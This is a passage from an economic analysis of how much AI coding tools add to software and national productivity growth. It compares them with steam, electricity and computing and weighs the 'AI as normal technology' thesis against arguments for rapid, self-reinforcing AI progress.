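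Newer agents could remove some of the bottlenecks. In the economists' model, a tool that helps at a late stage increases releases more than one that helps equally with writing code, because fewer human steps remain afterwards. If agents could review pull requests well enough that nobody had to check them, review would no longer hold back output. GitHub already offers an agent that does these reviews, and the company says a redesign has made them cheaper. The study's data stop in March 2026, so they cannot show whether later models have narrowed the gap between code and releases.

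Some steps are outside developers' control. Apple's staff review each new app before it goes on sale. The company told the New York Times that it reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours, but some developers have complained of longer waits this year, and one reported waiting about a month.

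## What annual coding gains would add to the economy

When productivity in the software industry grows faster, national productivity growth rises roughly in proportion to the industry's share of the economy. Software-producing industries accounted for 6.3% of the value added by American nonfarm businesses in 2017–24, according to the *Supplemental Appendix to AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026). In Bessen's national series, output per developer has grown 2.1 percentage points a year faster since 2022 than before. If AI caused all of that acceleration and raised the industry's total factor productivity growth by the same amount, AI coding would add 0.063 × 2.1 = 0.13 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. After ten years, output per hour would be about 1.3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

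The 6.3% is only roughly the right share. It covers publishers, cloud and internet services, and companies that design computer systems. American statisticians still group software publishers with newspapers, which makes the share too large. This is partly offset because the share leaves out most of the software that banks, shops and manufacturers write for themselves. Such own-account software makes up about 20% of American software investment, according to Bontadini and colleagues' 2025 draft of the same paper.

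### Break-even rates

Dividing an older technology's growth contribution by 0.063 gives the extra annual growth in software productivity that would match it. The table shows the result for each technology's full contribution and for only the part that came from TFP growth in producing the technology.

| | Full contribution, points a year | Extra software growth needed | TFP in producing it, points a year | Extra software growth needed |
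|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1850–70 | 0.38–0.41 | 6.0–6.5% | 0.21 | 3.3% |
| Electricity, 1919–29 (2021 estimate) | 0.37 | 5.9% | 0.07 | 1.1% |
| Electricity, 1919–29 (2001 estimate) | 0.98 | 15.6% | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| Computing, 1974–90 | 0.68 | 10.8% | 0.27 | 4.3% |
| Computing, 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 28.4% | 0.77 | 12.2% |

All of these rates assume that a gain in output per developer is an equal gain in TFP, that software stays at 6.3% of the economy, and that other industries gain nothing. The rates are in addition to the growth developers would have achieved without AI. If that growth continued at its old trend of 3.9% a year, output per developer would have to grow by about 10% a year in total to match steam's best decades and about 32% to match computing in the late 1990s. Between 2022 and 2025, it grew by 6.0% a year.

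The 0.13 points for AI coding count only progress in making software, while the full contributions of the other technologies include capital deepening and, for electricity, spillovers. The last two columns are therefore the fairer comparison. On that basis, AI coding's contribution is already larger than electricity's and about three-fifths of steam's, but only a sixth of computing's in the late 1990s. Relying on this narrow measure can mislead, however, because most of electricity's effect in the 1920s came from the factories that used it.

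Estimates based on the GitHub data vary widely with the stage of production measured. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tools increased their releases by about 7% a year and their pull requests by 26%. These rates don't describe the industry as a whole, but if its TFP had risen as fast as these developers' releases, AI coding would be adding 0.44 points a year, slightly more than steam at its peak. At the rate for pull requests, it would be adding 1.6 points, nearly as much as computing in the late 1990s.

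### When only the developers improve

Software companies also pay salespeople, managers, landlords and the owners of data centres. If AI only makes developers faster, the saving applies only to their pay.

That pay is a much smaller share of the economy than 6.3%. The United States has about 2.5 million developers across all industries. Assuming each costs an employer $180,000 a year with benefits, the total is $450 billion, or roughly 2% of what businesses outside farming produce. An extra 2.1 points a year on 2% of the economy adds 0.04 points. Matching steam would then take gains of about 19% a year instead of 6%.

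Fleming's figures for business software departments lead to a similar result. He found TFP growth of 0.6% a year, one-fifth of the assumed 3% growth in output per developer. If the same ratio applies to AI's gains, the 2.1 points become 0.4 points of TFP growth, and the contribution to the economy drops to 0.03 points a year.

Another error makes the estimate too low. The 6.3% is a share of value added, which excludes what software companies buy from other businesses, while Bessen's series measures the software itself. If those purchases take up a third of the industry's revenue, its sales equal about 9.5% of the economy's value added. If AI also makes every input more productive, including the purchased ones, the 2.1 points would add 0.20 points a year. The estimates therefore range from 0.03 to 0.20 points, and even the highest is only half of steam's peak.

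### If software becomes cheaper

If software's price fell quickly, its share of the economy would grow or shrink from 6.3%, depending, as with steel, on how strongly buyers responded. The next table shows what would happen if software's TFP grew by an extra 6% a year for 20 years and competition made sellers pass the whole gain on to buyers.

| Price elasticity of demand for software | Software's share after 20 years | Growth contribution in year 20, points |
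|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 6.3% | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 11.3% | 0.68 |

So far demand for software has been elastic, which increases the economy-wide gain from higher productivity. The software industries' share of value added rose from 5.2% in 2012–17 to 6.3% in 2017–24, even as their TFP growth more than doubled. This fits the elasticity of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 that Bessen's data imply.

Matching the computer boom would take 28% extra growth a year, which would change software's share of the economy too quickly to assume it stays at 6.3%. After ten years at that rate, an elasticity of 0.5 would cut the share to 1.8% and software's contribution from 1.79 points to about 0.5. An elasticity of 1.5 would raise the share to 22%, which is hard to imagine in a decade. Computing itself kept up its late-1990s pace for less than ten years.

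### Adding software used by other industries

Steam's total includes the gain from having more engines at work, so a full comparison should include the gain from having more software at work. But adding all of that gain to the 0.13 points would count some of it twice, because software companies use a lot of software, and any effect on their developers' output is already included in output per developer.

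The appendix by Bontadini and colleagues provides the figures needed to separate the two. In 2017–24, software capital earned 6.9% of business income, with 2.5 percentage points coming from software used within the software industries and 4.4 from software used in other industries. If software becomes 1% cheaper each year and other industries respond by using 1% more of it per worker, they add 0.044 percentage points to annual growth. Each percentage point of extra software productivity then adds 0.063 + 0.044 = 0.107 points.

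To match steam's full contribution in 1850–70, software productivity would have to grow by an extra 3.6% to 3.8% a year, instead of 6.0% to 6.5%. The 2.1-point gain since 2022 would contribute 0.22 points a year instead of 0.13.

This depends on buyers getting cheaper or better software, and official price indexes show no sign of that since 2022. The indexes may be wrong, and so may the figure for software use. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) explains that a firm renting software and computing power through the cloud often records the cost as a running expense, like electricity, so some of the software that other industries use is missing from their measured capital.

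### Software's contribution since 2017

Software as a whole has added far more to growth than AI coding would under these estimates. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) found that software products and software research supplied half of the 2% annual growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. That is about one percentage point a year, more than twice steam's contribution at its peak. Software also supplied half of the increase in productivity growth since 2012–17.

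| | 2012–17 | 2017–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Software industries' share of value added | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| TFP growth in those industries, % a year | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| **Contribution from making software, points a year** | **0.13** | **0.35** |
| Software capital's share of business income | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Growth in software capital per hour worked, % a year | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| **Contribution from using software, points a year** | **0.29** | **0.67** |
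| **Total, points a year** | **0.42** | **1.02** |
| Growth in labour productivity, % a year | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The total is this large partly because Bontadini and colleagues count the research behind new software as software, while national accounts list it under research and development. They identify this research using surveys that ask companies what their research is about. It came to $303 billion in 2022, nearly 45% of all business research. This research capital provides 0.35 of the 0.67 points from using software. Without it, software's total contribution would be about 0.67 points a year, a third of labour productivity growth instead of half.

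Part of the measured contribution from making software may also be a statistical artefact. According to the 2025 draft, the Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced a quality-adjusted price index for cloud services in its 2023 revision and applied it to data from 2016 onwards. This did not change GDP, but it shifted growth between industries. The software industries include cloud providers, so a better price index would raise their measured growth almost exactly when the comparison begins.

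### How much of it was AI

Bontadini and colleagues start the later period in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. But GitHub Copilot became generally available only in June 2022, and coding agents spread after the period covered by the data. AI coding can therefore have affected at most the last two and a half years of the seven-year period.

The economists also mean to include kinds of AI that were in use earlier, such as the machine learning behind online advertising and recommendations. But AI was a small part of software research. In 2022 companies spent $33 billion of their own money on AI research, about an eighth of what they spent on software research. If AI accounted for an eighth of the contribution from software research capital, it added about 0.04 points a year.

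The timing of investment also fits poorly with language models as the main cause. Maharaj and colleagues report that the publishing industry, which includes software publishers, more than doubled its investment in prepackaged and own-account software in 2022, but ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

If AI is generously credited with the whole acceleration in software's contribution in 2023 and 2024, 0.6 points a year, its contribution averages about 0.17 points a year over the seven years. The 2025 draft treats software as a reflection of AI's effect, but leaves open whether AI caused the acceleration and calls for more research. For AI coding alone, the 0.13 points calculated from Bessen's series is a better starting point than the full point a year from software.

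### A forecast of one point a year

For the longer run, Bontadini and colleagues forecast in their draft that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. They divide the economy into an "upstream" part, which produces knowledge such as software, designs, research and marketing, and a "downstream" part, which uses it. AI makes the upstream part more productive, so it acts as the microscope in Baily and colleagues' scheme, as well as the dynamo. Their formula comes to this:

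**extra growth = w·d + (w/s)·d**

Here w is the upstream part's share of the economy, d is the extra TFP growth that AI gives it each year, and s is labour's share of national income, which they set at 0.6. The first term is the direct gain from producing knowledge more efficiently. The second is the investment that follows, because firms buy more of something that keeps getting cheaper.

The estimate for the United States uses w = 0.15 and d = 2.5 points. The direct gain is 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.38 points and the induced investment adds 0.38 / 0.6 = 0.63, for a total of 1 point a year. The estimate for Europe uses w = 0.10 and d = 1, which gives a total of 0.27 points a year. The European values are lower because Europe invests less in knowledge and its software industries have improved more slowly. In 2015–19, making software added 0.17 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United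 States and 0.04 in a group of ten European Union countries.

The value of d is the weakest part of the forecast. TFP in American software industries grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster than in business as a whole in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. The economists attribute the whole increase of 2.6 points to generative AI, although most of the second period came before it was widely used. They then apply a similar gain to marketing, design and other research, where there is less evidence. The forecast also describes a steady state, and the model doesn't show how long the economy would take to reach it.

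If we count software alone and use the 2.1-point acceleration in Bessen's series, the same formula gives 0.35 points a year, close to steam's peak. About 0.07 points of this come from the additional buildings and ordinary machines that a richer economy would install. Crafts's totals for steam include only steam engines, railways and ships, so the comparable figure for software is 0.28 points a year.

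### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects far less. The working-paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates that all uses of AI, not only coding, will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from the tasks people do at work and applies Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small cost saving raises the economy's productivity by the size of the saving multiplied by the share of the economy it affects. According to MIT Sloan, AI could help with tasks that make up about 20% of work, but firms would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of all tasks within ten years. A total productivity gain of 0.66% then implies an average cost saving of about 13% on that 5% of tasks.

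GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity also encourages investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's published range for the GDP gain from AI as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

The gap between 0.07 points and a full point a year comes mostly from whether the gains happen once or continue. Acemoglu adds up savings on a fixed list of tasks and spreads them over a decade, so AI raises productivity once. Bontadini and colleagues assume that AI keeps raising the productivity of knowledge production every year. They also multiply by a larger share, 15% of the economy instead of 5% of tasks, and count the induced investment. Neither estimate includes the possibility that AI transforms science.

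Acemoglu's method is also sensitive to its inputs. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Their second method, an analogy with earlier technological revolutions, gave 0.8 to 1.3 points. A review cited by Bontadini and colleagues found forecasts of labour productivity growth ranging from 0.12 points a year, based on Acemoglu's work, to 3.5 points, from McKinsey.

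Coding is a useful check on Acemoglu's total because more is known about it than about most uses of AI. The two large studies of pull requests, at Microsoft and elsewhere, imply a combined gain of 56%, so each pull request takes 36% less of a developer's time. If every developer achieved this and their pay is about 2% of business output, the saving would be 0.7% of output, as much as Acemoglu estimates for all uses of AI over ten years. With the GitHub study's 1.3-fold rise in releases, the saving would be nearly 0.5%. But if the extra growth in Bessen's series since 2022 better reflects the average developer's gain, the saving so far is only about 0.1%. Acemoglu's figure therefore looks low if today's best results spread to all developers, and reasonable if they don't.

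### The productivity J-curve

AI's effect could also be larger than official figures suggest because of the productivity J-curve, the early dip that Agrawal and colleagues describe. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) presents a method for estimating the error in those figures.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output drops to 90. The redesign is a valuable asset, but the accounts don't record it, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. Once the redesign is finished, the ten return to production and the company makes 115 units a year. Measured output per worker rises by 28%, from 0.90 to 1.15, although the company is only 15% more productive than when it started. Plotted over time, the error in measured growth dips and then rises, like a letter J.

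For TFP, the error in a given year is:

**measured growth − true growth = i·(m − g) + u·h**

Here i is unrecorded investment as a share of true output, g is how fast that investment is growing, and m is measured TFP growth. The unrecorded assets that companies have already built earn a share u of true output and grow at a rate h. Early on, g is high and the first term makes measured growth too low. With i = 3%, m = 1%, g = 30%, u = 2% and h = 20%, the error is −0.87 + 0.40 = −0.47 points. Later the investment levels off while the assets keep producing. With i = 5%, m = 1%, g = 3%, u = 6% and h = 8%, the error is −0.10 + 0.48 = +0.38 points. (The percentages in both cases are invented.)

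Nobody can observe these assets directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred them from the stock market. If a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they treat the difference as unrecorded assets. After this correction, the level of American TFP was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Official statistics would therefore have understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The effect was largest for software, while the effect of AI was small but growing. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, which the method can wrongly count as useful assets.

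By the same formula, unrecorded investment in AI worth 1% of output and growing by 40% a year would hide nearly 0.4 percentage points of growth, as much as steam contributed at its peak. For American businesses outside farming, 1% of output is about $240 billion a year. Spending on data centres and AI research doesn't count towards this total, because the national accounts already record it as investment. The unrecorded investment would have to be in staff training, trial and error, and reorganisation.

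The dip may be shallower for AI than for earlier technologies. The 2025 draft by Bontadini and colleagues cites an argument by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that AI can reach users as a software update, through the computers and internet connections they already have. Steam needed new railway lines and ports. But AI also requires companies to reorganise, and in *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini and colleagues later found signs that businesses had invested too little in those changes.

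The J-curve makes both weak and strong productivity growth hard to interpret. Weak growth could mean that companies are still investing in AI, or that AI has little effect. Strong growth could come from AI, or from changes that companies made years ago when they moved to cloud computing. But the theory predicts that if hidden investment is the reason for weak growth today, measured productivity will later rise faster than true productivity.

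### American productivity in 2026

In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Three years after AI tools became common, productivity was growing no faster than its average for the current business cycle, which was 2.2% a year when the bureau updated it in March. It was still growing much faster than the 0.8% a year of 2012–17.

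Quarterly figures are too unstable to show more. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, revised down from a first estimate of 0.8% (Quartz, 2026), and 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The March update raised the average for the cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% because the bureau found that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. That routine revision was larger than the 0.13 percentage points a year that AI coding might be adding.

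An effect this small should be easier to see in the industries that make software. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector's average since 2010 was 7.7%. If the sector produces about 5.5% of GDP, the 6 points above that average added roughly 0.3 points to national growth that year.

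This is the most encouraging figure for AI in the official data, but it covers only one year, and developers may not be the main reason for it. The sector includes telecommunications, broadcasting and data centres, but excludes companies that design computer systems for others. A new data centre produces a lot with few employees, so the boom in building them raises the sector's output per worker even if developers don't write code any faster.

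Gains are less evident elsewhere. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major American industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics report that Targeted News Service summarised in November.

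## The "normal technology" argument and the case against it

Four years after ChatGPT's release, AI's effect on national productivity is still too small to see clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this because they think AI, like electricity, will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve. Critics reply that AI, unlike electricity, is already helping to build its successors.

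### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still transform the economy. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps far more intelligent than people. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control.

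The prediction depends on dividing progress into four stages. "Invention" is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. "Innovation" turns those methods into products, and "adoption" is the decision to use them. People and organisations then have to adapt. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with coding. Language models came first, then AI code editors, then people who used the editors to make simple apps. The last stage in his example is extremely personalised software.

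Adaptation is the slowest stage because it often requires many people to change together. In a September 2025 guide to the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. They expect slow effects even if models improve quickly, so they conclude that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis.

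They also think people overestimate how fast AI is spreading. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had only about 200 million. It had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day. They write that "deployment is not diffusion", because we can't tell from people's access to a tool how much they use it or for what.

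The example of thinking models can also support the other side. OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to think at length, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account this raised use dramatically. The better product removed the obstacle almost at once, without most users needing to learn anything or reorganise their work.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied the thesis to coding agents in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They compare software development to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is designing and writing the code, and the bottom is delivering a working product, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. Developers move back and forth between the layers and need to understand the code and the business in all three. AI compresses the middle layer and leaves the other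 two largely unchanged.

Their first piece of evidence is that developers never spent most of their time on code. A 2019 paper based on 6,000 Microsoft developers summarised earlier studies, which found that coding took 9% to 61% of working time. By the formula in Brooks's argument, instant coding would multiply output by 1.1 to 2.6. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, put the whole execution layer at "maybe one-third" of the work. Removing it would raise output by half.

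The essay also cites the gap between code and releases in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. It compares the eightfold increase in code from interactive agents with the 30% rise in releases from all three generations of tools. Interactive agents alone raised releases by only 20%, so using that figure would strengthen the essay's argument.

Their second piece of evidence is employment. Federal Reserve economists found that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The method misses self-employed engineers, so *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* suggests employment is probably healthier than this estimate implies. Still, growing 3 points a year more slowly for ten years would leave employment about a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been, even without mass layoffs.

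Narayanan and Kapoor looked for layoffs caused by AI and found other causes in every case they examined. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. New York now asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, and in the first full year none of more than 160 companies said yes. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies may prefer not to report automation as a reason.

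The third piece of evidence is SWE-chat, a dataset of conversations between coding agents and open-source developers who agreed to be recorded. Only 44% of the code the agents produced survived into the developers' commits. Developers asked for help understanding existing code more often than for new code (19% of requests against 13%). When they left the agent largely unsupervised, their commits introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of commits written by people alone.

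The survival figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer loses almost nothing by throwing away code that took an agent two minutes. A developer who asks for three versions and keeps the best has a survival rate of about a third. The vulnerabilities are stronger evidence, because they create work for somebody later. The developers also volunteered for the study, so they may not be typical.

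### Could better models shrink the outer layers?

Narayanan and Kapoor's boldest claim is that better models will not reduce the work of deciding and delivering. If they are right, most of the gain from AI coding has already happened, because the middle layer is now thin. Narayanan goes further and says the outer layers are "arguably expanding".

On the "normal technology" view, competition will keep people making decisions. Once AI can make a particular decision well, every company can delegate it, so making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage. Companies then compete on harder decisions, and people spend their time on those. Software keeps growing more complex, so on this view the process has no foreseeable end.

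That is a plausible account of what has happened so far, but it requires that people always make some decisions better than AI. If a model were better at all of them, a company that kept people in charge would be at a disadvantage. The argument is also more about where people's effort goes than about how much software they produce. A team that delegates last year's decisions can finish last year's kind of product sooner, even if it then chooses to build something more ambitious.

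*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that delivering has resisted AI because someone must be accountable for software that, for example, loses customers' data. One reason it gives is that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to ship critical code they haven't tested and understood. But unreliability is a limit of the models, so this reason is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that limited capability is not why the outer layers have resisted AI. The other reason is that laws and professional norms can require a person to take responsibility, which would still apply if the models improved.

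Even then, responsibility need not take a fixed amount of time. The head of an engineering department answers for millions of lines of code without reading them all, because trusted staff and tests have checked them. If agents earned similar trust, one person could answer for much more software. If execution is a third of the work, removing it would raise output by 50%. Removing it and also halving the time spent on the other two layers would triple output.

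Reliability has improved slowly so far. Narayanan and his team measured whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, knew when they had failed, and failed in ways that people could undo. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan hopes that reliability will keep improving and make automation easier. If it does, the bottom layer should get thinner, but the top one may not.

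### The case for rapid change

Most of what delayed the adoption of electric motors, such as expensive power and machines built to be driven by belts, has no counterpart in software. A software company can give its developers a new agent overnight, and they can try it on a copy of the code with little risk. Few regulations prevent this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this and argue that if AI hasn't replaced workers even in software, it will do so more slowly elsewhere. Their critics can answer that agents good enough to work alone have existed for a year or two at most, so even a fast technology would have had little time to replace workers.

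Capability has grown very quickly in that time. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The agents must produce finished projects, so they do part of the delivering as well as the executing, but the client's brief has already settled what to make.

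A gain like this could change behaviour abruptly. Suppose, for example, that checking an agent's work costs 20% as much as having a person do the project, the agent itself costs almost nothing, and a person redoes every failure.

| Agent's success rate | Checking | Redoing failures | Total, as a share of the human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 97.5% | 117.5% |
| 41.3% | 20% | 58.7% | 78.7% |
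| 90% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

An agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time wastes money, while one that succeeds 41.3% of the time cuts costs by a fifth. Adoption could therefore be negligible for years and then rise fast, without any change in institutions. But at a success rate of 90%, checking makes up two-thirds of the remaining cost, as the sandwich model predicts. To get costs much below 30% of their original level, clients would have to check less, which would require more reliable agents.

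AI has also solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, November 2026) discusses AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, released first by Anthropic and then by OpenAI. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, November 2026) describes AI solutions to two major problems in optimisation. One solution is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, which companies use to plan deliveries and production, for example.

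Four months earlier, Narayanan had said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from a few exceptions in narrow fields. That judgement now looks wrong for mathematics. His distinction between tasks that are easy and hard to verify has held up better, because a computer can check a proof. Experts had also chosen the problems long ago, so the AI did not have to decide what was worth proving. Product design has no equivalent automatic check, and someone still has to decide what is worth building.

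In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can. theahura sees no task that AI could never learn, because companies can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. That method could well extend AI into deciding and delivering. It would probably work less well where the results of a decision take years to appear, since a recording of someone choosing a product strategy doesn't show whether the choice was good.

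### When AI helps to build AI

The strongest reason to expect a break with the past is that AI progress can feed back on itself. AI models are made with software, so a model that writes better software can help researchers run more experiments and produce a better model, which helps even more with the next one. If each round is faster than the last, no trend from the age of steam or electricity is a useful guide. METR tentatively estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, which suggests that this feedback loop has begun.

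Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is a prominent advocate of this view. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate coding and then AI research, and progress speeds up at each step. Douthat (2025) interviewed him in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under a headline that forecast "Total A.I. Domination". In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point.

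Whether a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A standard equation for this, which the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use in their model of AI and growth, comes to:

**growth rate of ideas = q·R / Q³**

Here R is the amount of research, Q is the stock of ideas and q is a constant. The power of 3 comes from estimates for the whole economy. If the stock of ideas rises by 26%, Q³ doubles, so the same amount of research produces half the growth rate. To keep ideas growing at a constant rate, research has to grow three times as fast as the stock of ideas. AI would make progress accelerate only if each 1% improvement raised the effective amount of research by more than 3%. The threshold may be lower or higher in AI research, and one estimate of a doubled pace isn't enough to tell whether the companies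 are above it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. New medicines need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, no matter how clever the system that designed the drug. Narayanan distinguishes between AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like people, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Reaching one does not imply reaching another. He also finds the term "self-improvement" vague, since it could mean an automated search for better settings or the replacement of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world.

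This reply is convincing for medicine but much less so for software, where most experiments run on a computer and finish in minutes or days. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge, in a footnote to their guide in AI as Normal Technology, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

*Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, falls between the two camps. It expects coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier, but doubts that models can keep accelerating progress on their own. A speaker on *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, similarly warns that companies, governments and armies would still struggle to use even the best model.

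### Weak links across the economy

Economists also have a reason to expect slow effects that does not depend on institutions. Charles Jones of Stanford observes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks how many people in 1970, if told how much computers would improve, would have predicted that the American economy would keep growing by 2% a year.

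Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links can hold back a whole economy, as they do a software project. The space shuttle Challenger was full of excellent components, but one failed rubber seal destroyed it in 1986. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. Suppose that AI became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

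**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))**

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is the same calculation that limits the gain from unlimited code in a single project. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3.

| Share of the economy automated perfectly | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software, by their measure) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 33% (half of all paid work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
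| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

On these assumptions, infinite software would make Americans at most 2% richer. The 2% share covers little more than software publishers. With the 6.3% share for all software-producing industries, the limit is between 3% and 7%. AI coding could match steam's peak contribution of 0.41 points a year for only about 7 to 16 years before reaching that limit.

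The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people whose work AI takes over do no other work. In the second row, they account for half of all labour, measured by pay. If they could do the remaining jobs as well as the current workers, the model would give a gain of nearly 50% with an elasticity of 0.3, instead of about 19%. Many office workers would not be good electricians, at least at first, so the true gain would lie between the two.

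It also treats the set of automated tasks as fixed, though in the past that set has grown. If software could do only a fixed set of tasks and σ were below 1, its share of the economy should have shrunk as it became cheaper. Its share has grown instead, which suggests that software keeps taking over work that people or other equipment used to do. Jones and Tonetti find the same for machines in general. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950 but machines had kept improving, private-sector TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Faster code-writing alone therefore matters much less than the new tasks that cheap software lets businesses automate.

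The 87% is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their central finding is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they performed. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

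### The last few per cent

In the table, going from 95% automated to 99% doubles output when the elasticity is 0.3, and going from 99% to 100% removes the limit. Jones and Tonetti's model therefore gives very different futures depending on what happens to the last tasks. If people remain necessary for even 3% of tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They assume that this rate is 0.5% a year, well below today's growth, although everyone would be much richer by then.

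If machines can do every task, production no longer needs people. Machines make more machines and also produce ideas for better ones, so growth keeps accelerating. All income then goes to the owners of capital. In the model, income becomes infinite at a definite date. Because that is impossible, some limit left out of the equations would have to slow growth before then.

The dates depend on how fast automation spreads. When Jones and Tonetti assume that it continues at its historical pace, annual growth rises only from about 2% now to 2.5% in 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and that every task can eventually be automated, growth explodes around 2060. Automation and research speed each other up in both cases, but the remaining human tasks hold back growth until almost the end.

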